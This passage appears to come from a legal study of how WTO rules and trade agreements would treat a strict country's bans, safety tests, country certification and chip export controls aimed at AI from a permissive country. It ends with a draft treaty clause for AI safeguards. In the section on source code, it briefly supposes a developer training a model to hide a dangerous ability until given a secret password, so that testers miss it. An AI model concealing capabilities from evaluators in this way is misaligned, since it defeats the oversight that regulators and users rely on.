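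The United States then argued that it had nothing to change, since the Appellate Body had found only a failure of proof. A second panel rejected this in March 2007. The American government responded by announcing that it would withdraw its commitment on gambling, which GATS permits if the country negotiates compensation with the members affected. Antigua asked for about 3.4 billion dollars a year. In December 2007, an arbitrator valued its loss at 21 million dollars a year, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*. Antigua could ask to recover that amount by suspending its TRIPS obligations to the United States, for example by letting its residents copy American films.

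### Panama against Argentina

Argentina imposed heavier burdens on business with countries that did not cooperate on tax transparency. If an Argentine borrower paid interest to a lender in one of these countries, for example, the tax authorities treated the whole payment as profit. Reinsurers from these countries faced extra requirements, and some payments to them needed the central bank's approval. Panama challenged eight such measures.

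Panama lost because the panel had found the services "like" without examining how closely they competed. The panel presumed likeness from origin, although it recognised that a country's tax rules determined which list it was on, and it said it could not compare the actual services. According to the appeal ruling, WTO's *Argentina* (2016), the Appellate Body reversed the likeness finding and, as a result, every finding of a GATS violation. It did not decide whether the services were in fact like.

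The Appellate Body also rejected the panel's view that Argentina could impose heavier burdens to cancel out an "unintended competitive advantage" that suppliers gained from their countries' secrecy. It held that equal treatment depends only on whether a measure worsens the competitive position of foreign suppliers, and that the government must raise its reasons for the measure under the exceptions. By the same logic, if P's developers had saved 40 million dollars on testing, S could not charge them an extra 40 million dollars and call this equal treatment.

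Argentina had also failed to justify six of its measures under the exceptions. The panel accepted that they were necessary to enforce Argentine tax and money-laundering laws, but found that they failed the chapeau. Argentina's list counted some countries as cooperative when they had only started negotiations, so it did not reflect whether Argentina could obtain tax information. Panama itself was on the cooperative list.

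### Judging what happens abroad

S may have to defend a rule that depends on what developers or governments do in other countries. The leading case is *US – Shrimp* (1998). The United States refused shrimp from countries that did not make their trawlers use devices that let sea turtles escape from the nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained.

The Appellate Body accepted that a country may sometimes make access to its market depend on another government's policies. It found that the American rule helped conserve an exhaustible natural resource, an aim that GATT's general exceptions cover. It did not decide whether those exceptions have territorial limits, because the turtles migrated through American waters, which gave the United States a sufficient connection to them.

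The American rule failed the chapeau instead. Officials insisted that other countries adopt essentially the same programme as the United States, whatever their local conditions. They refused shrimp from boats that used the devices if the boats' home country was not certified. They had also negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four Asian complainants. The United States then agreed to certify comparably effective programmes and offered to negotiate with the Asian countries. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001, although the talks had not yet produced a treaty.

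This is consistent with *US – Gambling*. A country can prove that a measure is necessary without negotiating first, but if it negotiates with some governments, it should make similar efforts with others in the same position.

*EC – Seal Products* (2014) reached further beyond the importing country's territory. The EU banned most seal products because many Europeans considered commercial seal hunting cruel, and Canada and Norway challenged the ban. Kelly Shang and Rachel Du explain in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* that the panel asked whether the moral concern existed in European society and whether that society's own values made it a matter of public morals. The panel looked for evidence in the ban's text and legislative history and, to a limited extent, in a public survey.

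The Appellate Body agreed that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, but ruled that it too failed the chapeau. The EU had exempted products from traditional Inuit hunts, but in practice the exemption mostly helped Greenland, where some of the hunts resembled commercial ones, and the EU had done much less to help Canadian Inuit use it.

S's connection to P's AI is stronger than the EU's connection to Canadian seals, because an untested model can injure people in S. S could therefore rely on the exception for human life and health. It would need the public morals exception if it objected to harm in P, for example because a developer sold P's police a tool for identifying ethnic minorities. Shang and Du argue that this exception can justify sanctions against AI policies that undermine fundamental rights or national security. Their argument is convincing for fundamental rights but less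 convincing for national security, because the treaties have a separate exception for it with its own conditions. A panel would also look for an economic motive, as the panel on the American clean-energy credits did in January 2026.

### The security exception

The security exception has no chapeau, so a government that qualifies for it may discriminate openly. It allows a government to take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as a war or "other emergency in international relations".

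Some governments had long argued that a country could decide for itself whether the security exception applied. A WTO panel rejected this view in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), after Ukraine complained that Russia had restricted the routes Ukrainian goods could take across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that it could decide objectively whether there was an emergency. It defined an emergency broadly enough to include armed conflict, severe tension and general instability around a country, but not ordinary political or economic disputes.

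Russia met this test because the conflict with Ukraine had been the subject of UN resolutions and had led other countries to impose sanctions. The panel largely left Russia to define its own security interests and judge what was necessary to protect them, as long as it acted in good faith. In the panel's view, a government could not simply relabel a trade interest as a security interest. According to the Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions*, panels have ruled on the exception in four cases since 2019 and taken an objective approach.

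Shang and Du (2021) thought that the tensions over Hong Kong would probably count as an emergency, but a panel later disagreed. The United States had required goods from Hong Kong to carry a label naming China as their origin, and in December 2022 the panel found that relations had not deteriorated far enough to justify this. The United States appealed, so the report never became binding, but it suggests that serious diplomatic disagreement may not count as an emergency.

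If S and P trade normally and disagree only about AI testing, S would probably lose on this exception. It would have a better chance if attackers had used P's models to shut down S's power grid and P's government had refused to help stop them. The panel in the Russian case required the measure to have a plausible connection to the emergency, so S could more easily justify blocking P's hacking tools than P's translation software.

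Shang and Du also suggest relying on a separate clause that permits action to fulfil obligations under the UN Charter. They argue that the Charter obliges governments to promote human rights and that doing so helps maintain peace. No panel had ruled on the clause when they wrote. Their reading seems too broad, because a government could use it to restrict trade with almost any country whose human rights record it disliked. A decision by the UN Security Council would give S a much firmer basis.

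### A ban on all AI from P

Suppose a strict country, S, bans every AI product and service from a permissive country, P. As applied to the online interface, the ban would be a zero quota if S had opened the relevant service sector. The guidelines negotiators used to write their schedules in 1993 give a nationality requirement as an example of a zero quota.

S would also have trouble in a sector that it had never opened, because most-favoured-nation treatment still applies there. It could lawfully exclude all foreign AI services from that sector, but not P's alone. Nor would S be able to argue that P's services are unlike those from other countries, because a panel could presume they are alike when the ban names P and nothing else. For robots and cars, the ban would breach GATT's rule against import bans.

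S would therefore need an exception. Protecting people from dangerous AI is clearly an important aim, and the ban would do something to achieve it, although people in S could still download P's models. American authorities and banks tried to stop online gambling by blocking payments, but a free download involves no payment. These gaps in the ban would not defeat S's defence, since the panel in *US – Gambling* asked only whether the American ban contributed "at least to some extent" to its aims.

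S would have difficulty defending the ban because it has an obvious alternative, which is to require every model to pass its safety test. Suppose developers in P offer 50 models in S, and 10 have already passed the test. The ban excludes all 50, but the testing rule would exclude only the 40 untested ones. P would propose that rule, and S would have to explain why it would not work. S might succeed if P's law prevented inspectors from checking test results. Otherwise the ban would probably fail the necessity test.

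The ban might also fail the chapeau. If S admitted AI from a third country that had no testing rules either, S would be treating two similar countries differently and could hardly claim that safety was the reason.

TBT Article 2.2 probably would not apply, because the ban concerns only where a product comes from. That would not help the strict country, because GATT would still apply. The security exception would be its best defence, but only during a crisis.

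### A test for every model sold in S

S would have a much stronger legal case if it required every model to pass the same test, wherever the developer was based. P would have no obvious discrimination claim, and the rule would not depend on P's laws. P could still argue that S had set a zero quota for untested models. Takemasa Sekine similarly suggests in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* that the EU's AI Act could breach Article XVI if it kept some AI services out of the European market.

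That argument seems too broad when applied to a testing duty. The Appellate Body stressed that Article XVI concerns limits on quantity, and S would admit any number of developers that passed. If a quality requirement were a zero quota for everyone who failed it, a medical licensing exam would be a zero quota too. The argument would be stronger if S set a test that no existing model could pass.

P's better argument would be that the test favours S's developers in practice. Suppose the test costs 40 million dollars per model. If S's largest developer earns 800 million dollars a year in S and P's developer earns 100 million there, the test costs them 5 percent and 40 percent of a year's revenue respectively. S would reply that its own small developers face the same burden. A panel would compare foreign suppliers as a group with domestic suppliers as a group, so the outcome would depend on the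 whole market.

If P won that argument, S would need to show that its test was necessary. P might propose that S accept results from qualified laboratories in P, which could be much cheaper for developers there. S would have difficulty refusing if those laboratories were as reliable as its own. P might instead propose that developers declare their own models safe. S could answer that this would not give the level of protection it wanted. France won with a similar argument in *EC – Asbestos*, where the Appellate Body rejected careful handling of asbestos as a reasonable alternative to a ban.

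Careless exemptions would put S's defence at risk under the chapeau. If S exempted only models built by its own universities, P could compare the exemption to the American law on horse racing. S could instead exempt all non-commercial research models, provided that P's universities qualified on the same terms.

The test for cars would probably have to satisfy TBT Article 2.2 if it covered the car's characteristics. The comparison with alternatives is much the same as under the general exceptions, but P would have to prove that the test was more restrictive than necessary. S would not need the security exception, so it could keep the test in place in peacetime.

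### Certifying whole countries

Third, S could admit AI only from countries with adequate regulation. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, if they had adopted minimum safety standards and could enforce them. The paper suggests, for example, that governments license the development of any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

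Under a proposal by Trager and colleagues, participating countries would refuse goods whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries, and the certifying organisation could require both restrictions for certification. Trager and colleagues modelled the idea on the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. A country with permissive rules would lose customers in participating countries until it tightened those rules.

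Certification has an advantage over banning P by name. Panama's case suggests that P could not rely on a presumption of likeness against a certification rule, and would have to show that its chatbots compete with those from certified countries.

For goods, a 1952 GATT panel ruling is a problem for S. Belgium charged a levy on public purchases of goods from countries that lacked a system of family allowances like its own. The panel found that this breached most-favoured-nation treatment because it made equal treatment depend on other countries' social policies. P could make the same complaint about certification, so S would again need an exception.

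Trager and colleagues think their proposal would probably pass the necessity test, as long as the controls reduced the risks and followed international standards. That seems plausible for dangerous models, but not for every product the proposal covers. If a furniture company in P used an uncertified model to design a chair, the chair would be no more dangerous than any other. Refusing it might put pressure on P, but would not directly protect people in S.

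Another weakness is that a developer in P might pay for every test that certified countries require and still be unable to sell there because P's government had not joined. In *US – Shrimp*, the Appellate Body criticised the United States for refusing turtle-safe shrimp on the same basis. S could solve this by letting individual developers in uncertified countries apply for approval, but this would weaken the pressure on P because its most careful companies could export without any change in the law. S would also need to accept different rules that worked equally well and give P a fair chance to contest a decision.

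Certification by S alone would raise the suspicion that S was protecting its own industry. An international standard would give a panel evidence that S's concern was widely shared and that experts considered the measure effective. A common list would also make it harder for S to exempt friendly countries. S might also benefit from the presumption in TBT Article 2.5, and GATS requires panels to take international standards into account when they assess technical standards for services.

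The benefit depends on who wrote the standard. In *US – Tuna II* (2012), the Appellate Body refused to treat a rule on dolphin-safe fishing as an international standard, partly because countries could join the body that set it only by invitation. An AI organisation would therefore need to be open to every WTO member on equal terms from the beginning for its standards to qualify. Trager and colleagues suggest instead that a small group of countries might start the organisation and admit others later.

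Trager and colleagues also describe their measures as legitimate technical barriers under the TBT Agreement. This is doubtful for country certification. In *EC – Seal Products*, the Appellate Body held that the EU's ban was not a technical regulation because it depended mainly on who had hunted the seals and why, rather than on the products' characteristics. A rule that depends on whether P's government has a certificate has even less to do with a product's characteristics. The Article 2.5 presumption might then be unavailable, although S could still cite the standard in arguing under the general exceptions.

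The security exception would not cover most of this scheme. P could remain uncertified for having too few inspectors, which would not be an emergency.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU already has a law that resembles S's testing duty. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024 and later amended, applies to any company that supplies AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the company is based. It also covers some foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of emotion recognition at work, and sets detailed duties for systems it classifies as high-risk.

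Sekine explains that importers must check a high-risk system before they put it on the European market. They must confirm that the foreign developer has carried out the required assessment, prepared technical documents, attached the EU's conformity mark and appointed a representative in the EU. An importer that has reason to believe the system does not comply may not sell it.

These duties apply to European and foreign developers alike, so the Act is much safer under trade law than a ban on AI from permissive countries. The exception is the duty to appoint a representative, which applies only to foreign developers. GATS allows formally different treatment if it does not make it harder for foreign companies to compete, and a representative would cost little compared with the Act's other requirements. The EU could also argue that its regulators need someone in the EU to answer for the system.

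Sekine considers the necessity test the biggest hurdle for the Act under the GATS exceptions. The EU would have to pass it only if a complainant first proved a breach. Because no supplier may offer the banned practices, *US – Gambling* gives a complainant a good starting point there if the EU has made a relevant commitment. But a ban on a particular use is easier to defend than a ban on a whole industry. For high-risk systems, a complainant would have to show that the paperwork or assessments shut out foreign suppliers, and then propose a less restrictive measure that protected Europeans equally well.

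The EU would have a better defence if the official European standards bodies adopted standards from worldwide organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization, wherever those were strict enough. Under the Act, high-risk systems that follow the European bodies' standards are presumed to comply. But a European standard is not an international one, so it would not by itself trigger the presumption in the TBT Agreement.

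Sekine notes that the EU tends to favour applying services rules to digital trade, while its AI Act mostly treats AI systems as products. A complainant could use the Act's structure to argue that the stricter rules on goods should apply.

### Models trained under another country's copyright law

The Act goes further on copyright by trying to influence what developers do before they reach the European market. Companies that supply general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' right to opt out of commercial data mining. According to Recital 106, an explanatory passage in the Act, this requirement applies wherever the developer copied the works.

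Suppose a developer trains a model in Japan on the archive of a newspaper whose website has a machine-readable opt-out. The copying may be lawful in Japan, but under the recital the developer should have respected the opt-out if it wanted to sell the model in the EU. It might have to train a second model for Europe or stay out of the market. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* confirms that the recital targets training in places with laxer rules.

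Whether European law imposes this duty is uncertain. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that recitals are not binding and that Article 53, which contains the copyright duty, does not mention copying abroad. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (João Pedro Quintais, 2025) examines whether the Act improperly extends EU rules beyond Europe, since copyright is territorial and the law of the country where copying takes place normally governs it. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports Quintais's view that the recital creates more confusion than clarity. *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence* (Milejska, 2026) likewise finds that the conflict with territoriality leaves developers outside the EU uncertain about their legal position.

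Trade law would not necessarily forbid the duty. The duty applies equally to European and foreign developers, and TRIPS lets countries give more protection than it requires. If a complainant proved a breach, perhaps because the duty in practice kept Japanese models out, the EU's defence would be weaker than for its safety rules, because training a model on a newspaper against the owner's wishes does not make the model more likely to injure anyone.

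The EU might argue that it was enforcing its copyright law, since the exceptions cover measures that secure compliance with lawful domestic rules. But if EU copyright law does not apply to copying in Japan, the EU has nothing to enforce there. The EU could also invoke public morals, arguing that Europeans consider such copying unfair. The recital makes this harder because it justifies the duty as a way to ensure a level playing field among developers. That is a commercial aim, and under the Appellate Body's ruling in Panama's case, a government cannot defend unequal treatment merely as a way to offset a competitor's regulatory advantage.

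A binding rule justified by authors' rights would be easier to defend than one justified by competition. The EU could also let developers pay copyright owners instead of retraining their models, which would restrict trade less and might help authors more.

### Denying chips to P

Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, governments could also put pressure on P by refusing to sell it advanced chips. GATT restricts this too, because its rule against bans and quotas and its most-favoured-nation rule both apply to exports. If S sold chips to every country except P, P would have a strong claim, and S would need an exception.

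China brought a similar complaint against the United States in December 2022, after the US government restricted exports of advanced chips. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* explains that China accuses the United States of trying to preserve its technological lead, while the United States relies on the security exception because the chips could help modernise China's military. No panel is known to have ruled.

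The part of the security exception at issue in that dispute covers trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and it does not require an emergency. It would help S if P's army used the chips, but it would fit poorly if S objected that civilian developers in P had skipped safety tests. If it did not apply, S would have to prove an emergency or rely on the general exceptions.

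Under the general exceptions, S would argue that developers in P need the chips to train dangerous models. That argument depends on whether P could buy equivalent chips elsewhere. If it could, S would lose some sales without protecting anyone. Trager and colleagues note that members of existing export control groups follow a "no undercut" policy, under which they do not sell what another member has refused to sell. A similar agreement on chips would make each country's controls more effective and therefore easier to justify.

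S would also have to explain why it did not choose a less restrictive measure. If P ordered 10,000 chips, of which 2,000 were for hospitals and weather forecasting, S could supply those 2,000 without helping anyone train a dangerous model. It could sell the remaining 8,000 on condition that the data centre rented them only to developers that tested their models. A panel would accept a total refusal only if S showed that it could not verify such promises.

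Shang and Du distinguish between export restrictions meant to end another country's policy and those meant to keep a country's own citizens from becoming accomplices to it. This distinction could help S defend a restriction on public morals grounds. If people in S objected to supplying chips for a surveillance system in P, S could argue that refusing to sell protected their consciences even if P found another seller. An ordinary disagreement over safety testing would make a weaker moral case, so S would do better to defend the restriction as protecting human life and health.

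P's developers might not need to import the chips, because they could rent computing power online from a data centre in S. S could order its cloud companies not to serve these developers. GATS has no general ban on export restrictions like the one in GATT, so P would probably find this order harder to challenge than a ban on exporting the chips.

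## Do other trade agreements forbid lowering standards to attract AI?

WTO law leaves Country P free to exempt AI developers from testing, but P could give up that freedom in another trade agreement. Many such agreements contain a non-derogation clause, a promise not to weaken standards to attract trade or investment. Governments wrote these clauses to protect workers and the environment, and no known agreement has one for AI. Panels have ruled on labour promises in two agreements, and the rulings are a good guide to how panels would treat an AI clause.

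### From NAFTA to labour chapters

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which bound Canada, Mexico and the United States from 1994 to 2020, contained an early provision against lowering standards to attract investment. Article 1114, reproduced in the NAFTA Secretariat's *North American Free Trade Agreement* (2015), calls it "inappropriate to encourage investment by relaxing domestic health, safety or environmental measures". It adds that a government "should not" waive such measures, or offer to, to gain or keep an investment.

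P's exemption from safety testing would fit this description well, and the article covered all investments in a country's territory, including those of its own companies. But a complainant had to show that the government relaxed its rules to attract an investor, which governments seldom admit. The article also did not apply to a country that had never required testing, because that country had nothing to waive. Even a clear case led only to consultations between the two governments.

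Later agreements moved these promises into separate chapters on labour and the environment, and often replaced "should not" with "shall not". In these chapters, governments usually promise not to weaken labour or environmental laws to encourage trade or investment. They also promise not to let a "sustained or recurring course of action or inaction" leave those laws unenforced "in a manner affecting trade". The conditions in the second promise keep ordinary workplace disputes out of trade law, but they proved very hard to meet in the first case.

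### Guatemala's unenforced court orders

The United States brought that case under CAFTA-DR, its trade agreement with five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. Banks (2021) describes it as the first dispute over labour obligations in a trade agreement to reach a panel ruling. Guatemalan employers had dismissed workers for union activity, and the authorities had not enforced court orders in the workers' favour. The United States lost even though the panel accepted that this had happened to 74 workers at eight worksites (*The CAFTA Guatemala Labor Panel Report*, 2017).

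Guatemala argued that "in a manner affecting trade" required the United States to show a change in prices or trade flows. The panel rejected this argument in a report published by USTR, because an employer that saves money by breaking the law may keep it as profit, and a change in the exchange rate can hide any effect on prices. It held that a failure affects trade if it gives some competitive advantage to an employer engaged in trade between the countries. The United States did not have to calculate the advantage, obtain the employer's accounts or prove that Guatemala intended the result.

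But the panel refused to presume that every failure at an exporting company gave it an advantage. It found an advantage at only one company, the garment maker Avandia. In November 2006, Avandia dismissed all nine members of a new union's provisional committee. Eight days later, a court ordered the company to reinstate them, but after nine months it had taken back only two, in lesser jobs. The panel inferred that Avandia had avoided the risk of collective bargaining for a substantial period.

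The evidence about other companies was weaker. Another garment maker, Fribo, reinstated 15 workers about three months after a court ordered it to, and nobody had shown how the delay affected the union. The United States proved only two unlawful dismissals at Solesa, a rubber producer, and did not prove that Solesa exported to any CAFTA-DR country.

The United States had therefore shown only one failure that affected trade, and one failure is not a recurring course of inaction. The panel was willing to assume that the failures at all eight worksites formed such a course, but it had no evidence that the course as a whole affected trade.

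Country S could lose in the same way. Suppose P has a testing law and signs a similar clause that covers AI, but its regulator then ignores eight untested models. Developers sell seven only in P, and the eighth goes into household robots sold to S. S could easily show that the robot maker gained an advantage by saving 40 million dollars on tests, but that would again be a single failure. Requiring a recurring course suits AI badly, because one powerful model can do more damage than many weak ones.

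P could also use a defence in CAFTA-DR that excuses a government if its inaction reflects a reasonable exercise of discretion or an honest decision about resources. The panel required Guatemala to prove this defence, and a small country with three AI inspectors might well be able to do so.

Negotiators soon changed the rule on trade effects. According to Banks, defining the disputed phrase was key to reaching agreement on USMCA, which replaced NAFTA in 2020. Under USMCA's labour chapter, a failure satisfies this rule if it involves a company or industry that makes traded products or competes with imports. A panel must also presume an effect on trade unless the accused government disproves it. The complainant must still show a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction.

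### Korea's duty to protect unions

The European Union avoided the question of trade effects in a case against South Korea, which a panel of experts decided in January 2021. Their trade agreement contains a clause on enforcement much like Guatemala's, but the EU relied instead on Article 13.4.3, in which both sides "commit to respecting, promoting and realising" fundamental labour rights, in line with their obligations as ILO members.

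Korea replied that the chapter covered only the trade-related aspects of labour. Peers (2021) explains that the panel rejected this argument partly because the article setting out the chapter's scope begins "Except as otherwise provided". The panel also thought that a promise to abolish all forced labour could not apply only to workers in export industries. It distinguished the Guatemalan case, which concerned a failure to enforce domestic law. The EU argued that Korea's law itself fell below a minimum standard, so the EU did not have to show any effect on trade.

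The panel found that Korea had wrongly kept self-employed, dismissed and unemployed people out of unions and required union officials to be members. The EU lost its claim that Korea had been too slow to ratify four ILO conventions. Korea had promised only "continued and sustained efforts", and the panel was satisfied because the government had sent bills on three of the conventions to parliament.

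Under the agreement, Korea only had to make its "best efforts" to follow the panel's advice, and the EU could not impose trade sanctions if Korea refused. *The EU-Korea Labour Dispute* nevertheless credits the dispute with leading Korea to ratify three conventions. The dispute probably helped, although the Korean government had proposed ratification before the panel ruled.

A promise of this kind would suit S better than a non-derogation clause, because it also binds a country that has never regulated. But the panel was able to rely on the ILO's detailed work on what freedom of association requires. According to Peers, the panel hinted that the principles on forced labour, child labour and discrimination were less clear, which could make them harder to enforce. AI principles are vaguer still. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, for instance, requires governments to address risks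 to human rights and democracy but gives them wide discretion over how to regulate private companies. If P promised to "realise" the convention's principles, a panel might not conclude that P had to require a safety test.

### The EU–UK rebalancing clause

The EU feared that Britain would undercut European companies after Brexit by loosening its rules. Their 2020 trade agreement therefore bars either side from lowering its labour, social, environmental or climate protection below the level at the end of that year, if doing so affects trade or investment. A government that ignores a ruling against it can lose trade benefits, which is a stronger remedy than the EU had against Korea.

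The agreement also contains a rebalancing clause, and *A Few Quick Thoughts on the "Rebalancing" Provisions* (2020) reproduces its draft text. If "significant divergences" between the two sides' rules have a material impact on trade or investment, either side may take measures to correct the effect, even if neither has breached the agreement. The measures must be strictly necessary, proportionate and based on reliable evidence.

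Suppose P and S signed such a clause and extended it to AI. S could announce a 4 percent duty on P's robots to offset the $400 that P's developer saves on each robot. The two governments would have 14 days to consult. P would then have five days to request arbitration, and the tribunal would have 30 days to rule. If the tribunal missed the deadline, S could impose the duty and P could retaliate in proportion until the ruling came.

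S would not need to show that P had given its developer a financial contribution, as it would under subsidy law. It would still need to show that the difference in rules had caused the change in trade, and causation was also the problem for the United States in *Japan – Film*. Either party could use the clause, so P could propose measures against S if S tightened its test and P's exports fell.

The blog post that reproduces the clause calls it a potentially powerful new trade remedy, but suggests governments may rarely use it because arbitrators can review a measure before it takes effect. Neither side is known to have used it. The clause covers labour and social protection, the environment, climate and subsidies, but not AI itself. A rule that protected factory workers from dangerous robots might count as labour protection, but a test for chatbots would not.

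### What trade agreements say about AI

Few trade agreements mention AI, and those that do rarely create duties. *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* (Kushe and Mugdha, 2025) counts 18 agreements with AI provisions, most of which are promises to try. Other counts use different definitions but are also low. *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (Global Issues, 2025) puts the share at about 2.5 percent of trade agreements worldwide. It also finds 14 agreements in the Asia-Pacific region, nine of which have provisions specifically on AI.

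Some of the earliest AI provisions appear in digital economy agreements, which cover data, online payments and similar subjects and usually don't cut tariffs. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in June 2020. Li and Tanita (2024), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, compare its AI article with those in four later agreements, all involving Singapore or the United Kingdom. DEPA encourages governments to promote ethical AI frameworks and to consider principles such as transparency and fairness. The later agreements add cooperation in areas such as research and information exchange. None of the five defines AI, and their AI provisions are only 150 to 350 words long.

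P could sign any of these agreements without changing its exemptions. It could satisfy a promise to promote ethical frameworks by publishing a voluntary code, even if no developer followed it.

Some researchers count a wider range of provisions as relevant to AI. Khorana and Mahate examine 16 agreements involving 50 countries and measure their rules on privacy, data flows, open government, the location of computing, and domestic data infrastructure. A country could score highly in all five areas without requiring anyone to test an AI model.

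Negotiators can write trade agreements that require governments to adopt particular laws. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada and Australia, requires each government to have laws against fraudulent online trade and a legal framework for protecting personal information. These duties could apply to an AI developer that deceives its customers or mishandles their data. They do not cover dangerous AI capabilities, and a government can meet the privacy duty by enforcing companies' voluntary promises.

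Southeast Asian governments may go further. The ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) predicted that the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement would require common safeguards for "high-impact" models. Such a requirement would be the clearest treaty duty of its kind. Negotiators concluded the agreement in May 2026 and planned to sign it in November, according to Abu Hassan's *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November* (2026). ASEAN's official statement (2026) is less specific and lists AI only as one of the areas the agreement covers.

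The European Parliament has asked the European Commission to work towards a "global minimum floor of protections" against the most serious AI risks and a WTO working group on AI. Both are requests to the EU's own negotiators. No known trade agreement yet requires a party to adopt AI safety tests or keep the ones it has.

### Source code and algorithms

Many digital trade rules restrict S instead. CPTPP forbids governments from demanding the source code of mass-market software from another member country as a condition for its import, sale or use. Software companies wanted this protection because a government could pass their code to local competitors. USMCA extends the ban to algorithms expressed in source code, but lets a regulator or court demand access for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure.

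Suppose S and P have a clause like USMCA's, and a robot from P injures a child in S. S's regulator could demand the robot's code because it would be investigating a specific accident. If S instead required every developer to hand over its code before releasing a model, P could argue that a routine demand is not a specific inspection. S would answer that it inspects each model separately, but the broader the demand, the weaker that answer would be. No panel is known to have decided the question.

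S could avoid the problem by testing how a model behaves without reading its code. For example, it could ask a chatbot thousands of questions about making weapons and record the answers. This would work less well if a developer had trained the model to hide an ability until it received a secret password. Examiners might need the weights to find such an ability.

Kushe and Mugdha note that current clauses do not mention model weights, safety documentation or audits. S could argue that weights are numbers that training produces, not source code that a programmer wrote. This fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, but a developer could reply that the weights encode an algorithm. Kushe and Mugdha recommend that future agreements state that source-code protection does not stop governments from asking for some kinds of information, such as a system's security design. They also want governments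 to notify one another of AI safety incidents that may cross borders.

### The American reciprocal agreements

Since 2025, the United States has negotiated agreements in which partners make digital commitments in exchange for more predictable American tariffs. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, lists ten concluded "Agreements on Reciprocal Trade" and describes them as binding. The partners are Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. The American arrangements with the EU, India, Korea and the United Kingdom are looser frameworks for further talks.

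In the agreement it signed with the United States in October 2025, for example, Malaysia promises not to impose digital services taxes or customs duties on electronic transmissions. It may not require American companies to hand over source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. It must also consult the United States before signing a digital trade agreement with another country that would jeopardise essential American interests.

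The consultation duty could matter for AI safety because it gives the United States a chance to object if Malaysia wants to join a treaty with strict testing rules. The duty includes no formal veto, but the risk of higher tariffs might have a similar effect.

Malaysia also promised to ban imports made with forced labour. So the United States was willing to require a partner to adopt a protective law, but on AI it used its bargaining power mainly to protect its companies' access to foreign markets. CCIA suggests the agreements could become a template for lasting digital trade commitments.

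### The E-Commerce Agreement and duties on downloads

Australia, Japan and Singapore led talks among a large group of WTO members on common rules for online trade. The talks produced an Agreement on Electronic Commerce in 2024. Early drafts contained rules on data flows and source code. Bot Populi argued that barring governments from demanding source code would make it harder for them to hold AI companies accountable. The United States withdrew its support for such rules in 2023, and the negotiators left them out of the final text.

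The final text is thus less of an obstacle to S's safety test than CPTPP or USMCA. But it does not help S against P either, because although it requires governments to protect online consumers and personal data, it contains no duties on AI safety.

Other members have blocked its addition to the WTO's rules, so 66 of its supporters decided at the Yaoundé conference in March 2026 to apply it among themselves in the meantime. It will enter into force once 45 have accepted it, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*. The United States, Brazil and India are not taking part.

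The group, which has since grown to 67, wants the WTO's director-general to be the official keeper of acceptances and the WTO's staff to provide support, including in disputes. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that this drew objections at a General Council meeting in July. India asked on what institutional basis the arrangement operated. Pakistan did not object to the agreement's content, but complained that nobody had consulted the other members. The American delegation said that the agreement "is not a WTO agreement". The group replied in writing in September.

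Supporters of an AI agreement would probably face the same problem as in the e-commerce dispute. They could sign it among themselves, but a single member could keep it out of the WTO system.

The agreement's best-known rule is a permanent ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. The temporary ban for all WTO members lapsed at Yaoundé. It had lapsed once before, after the failed Seattle conference of 1999, and ministers restored it two years later. At Yaoundé, the United States wanted a long extension, while Brazil wanted a short one so that members could review the ban as AI and 3D printing developed. Some developing countries have long wanted to collect these duties. Bot Populi cites an estimate by the South Centre's Rashmi Banga that developing and least developed countries lost $56 billion in tariff revenue between 2017 and 2020.

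In theory, S could now charge a duty when someone in S downloads weights from P, unless S has promised otherwise in another agreement. This would be a poor way to restrain P, because the duty would not make the model safer. If the weights counted as goods, most-favoured-nation treatment would also normally require S to charge the same duty on tested models from stricter countries.

### Drafting a clause for AI

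An AI clause could avoid Guatemala's result if it dropped the conditions that defeated the United States and set a minimum that applied even to a country with no AI rules. In plain words, it might read:

> Each country will keep its AI safeguards at or above the minimum in the annex, and will not waive, weaken or fail to enforce them. A single exemption for one model breaks this promise, whatever the government's reason. If a developer supplies the exempted model, or a product containing it, abroad, a panel will presume that the exemption affects trade unless the government proves otherwise. Each government will publish its exemptions and give the panel the test records it requests. A government may replace a safeguard with another that protects people equally well.

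The annex is the most important part. Without it, P could keep its exemptions simply because it had never required tests. The annex would have to specify, for example, which models need testing for dangerous abilities and which incidents developers must report. If it required only that AI be "safe and trustworthy", a panel would have a much less definite standard to apply than the Korean panel had.

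The clause counts a single exemption because the United States could link only one to trade in Avandia's case. It borrows the presumption of a trade effect from USMCA. It includes a duty to hand over records because the Guatemalan panel acknowledged that it could not make anyone disclose information. P could not defend an exemption by citing a shortage of inspectors, though S might have to offer a poorer partner money or training to get it to agree.

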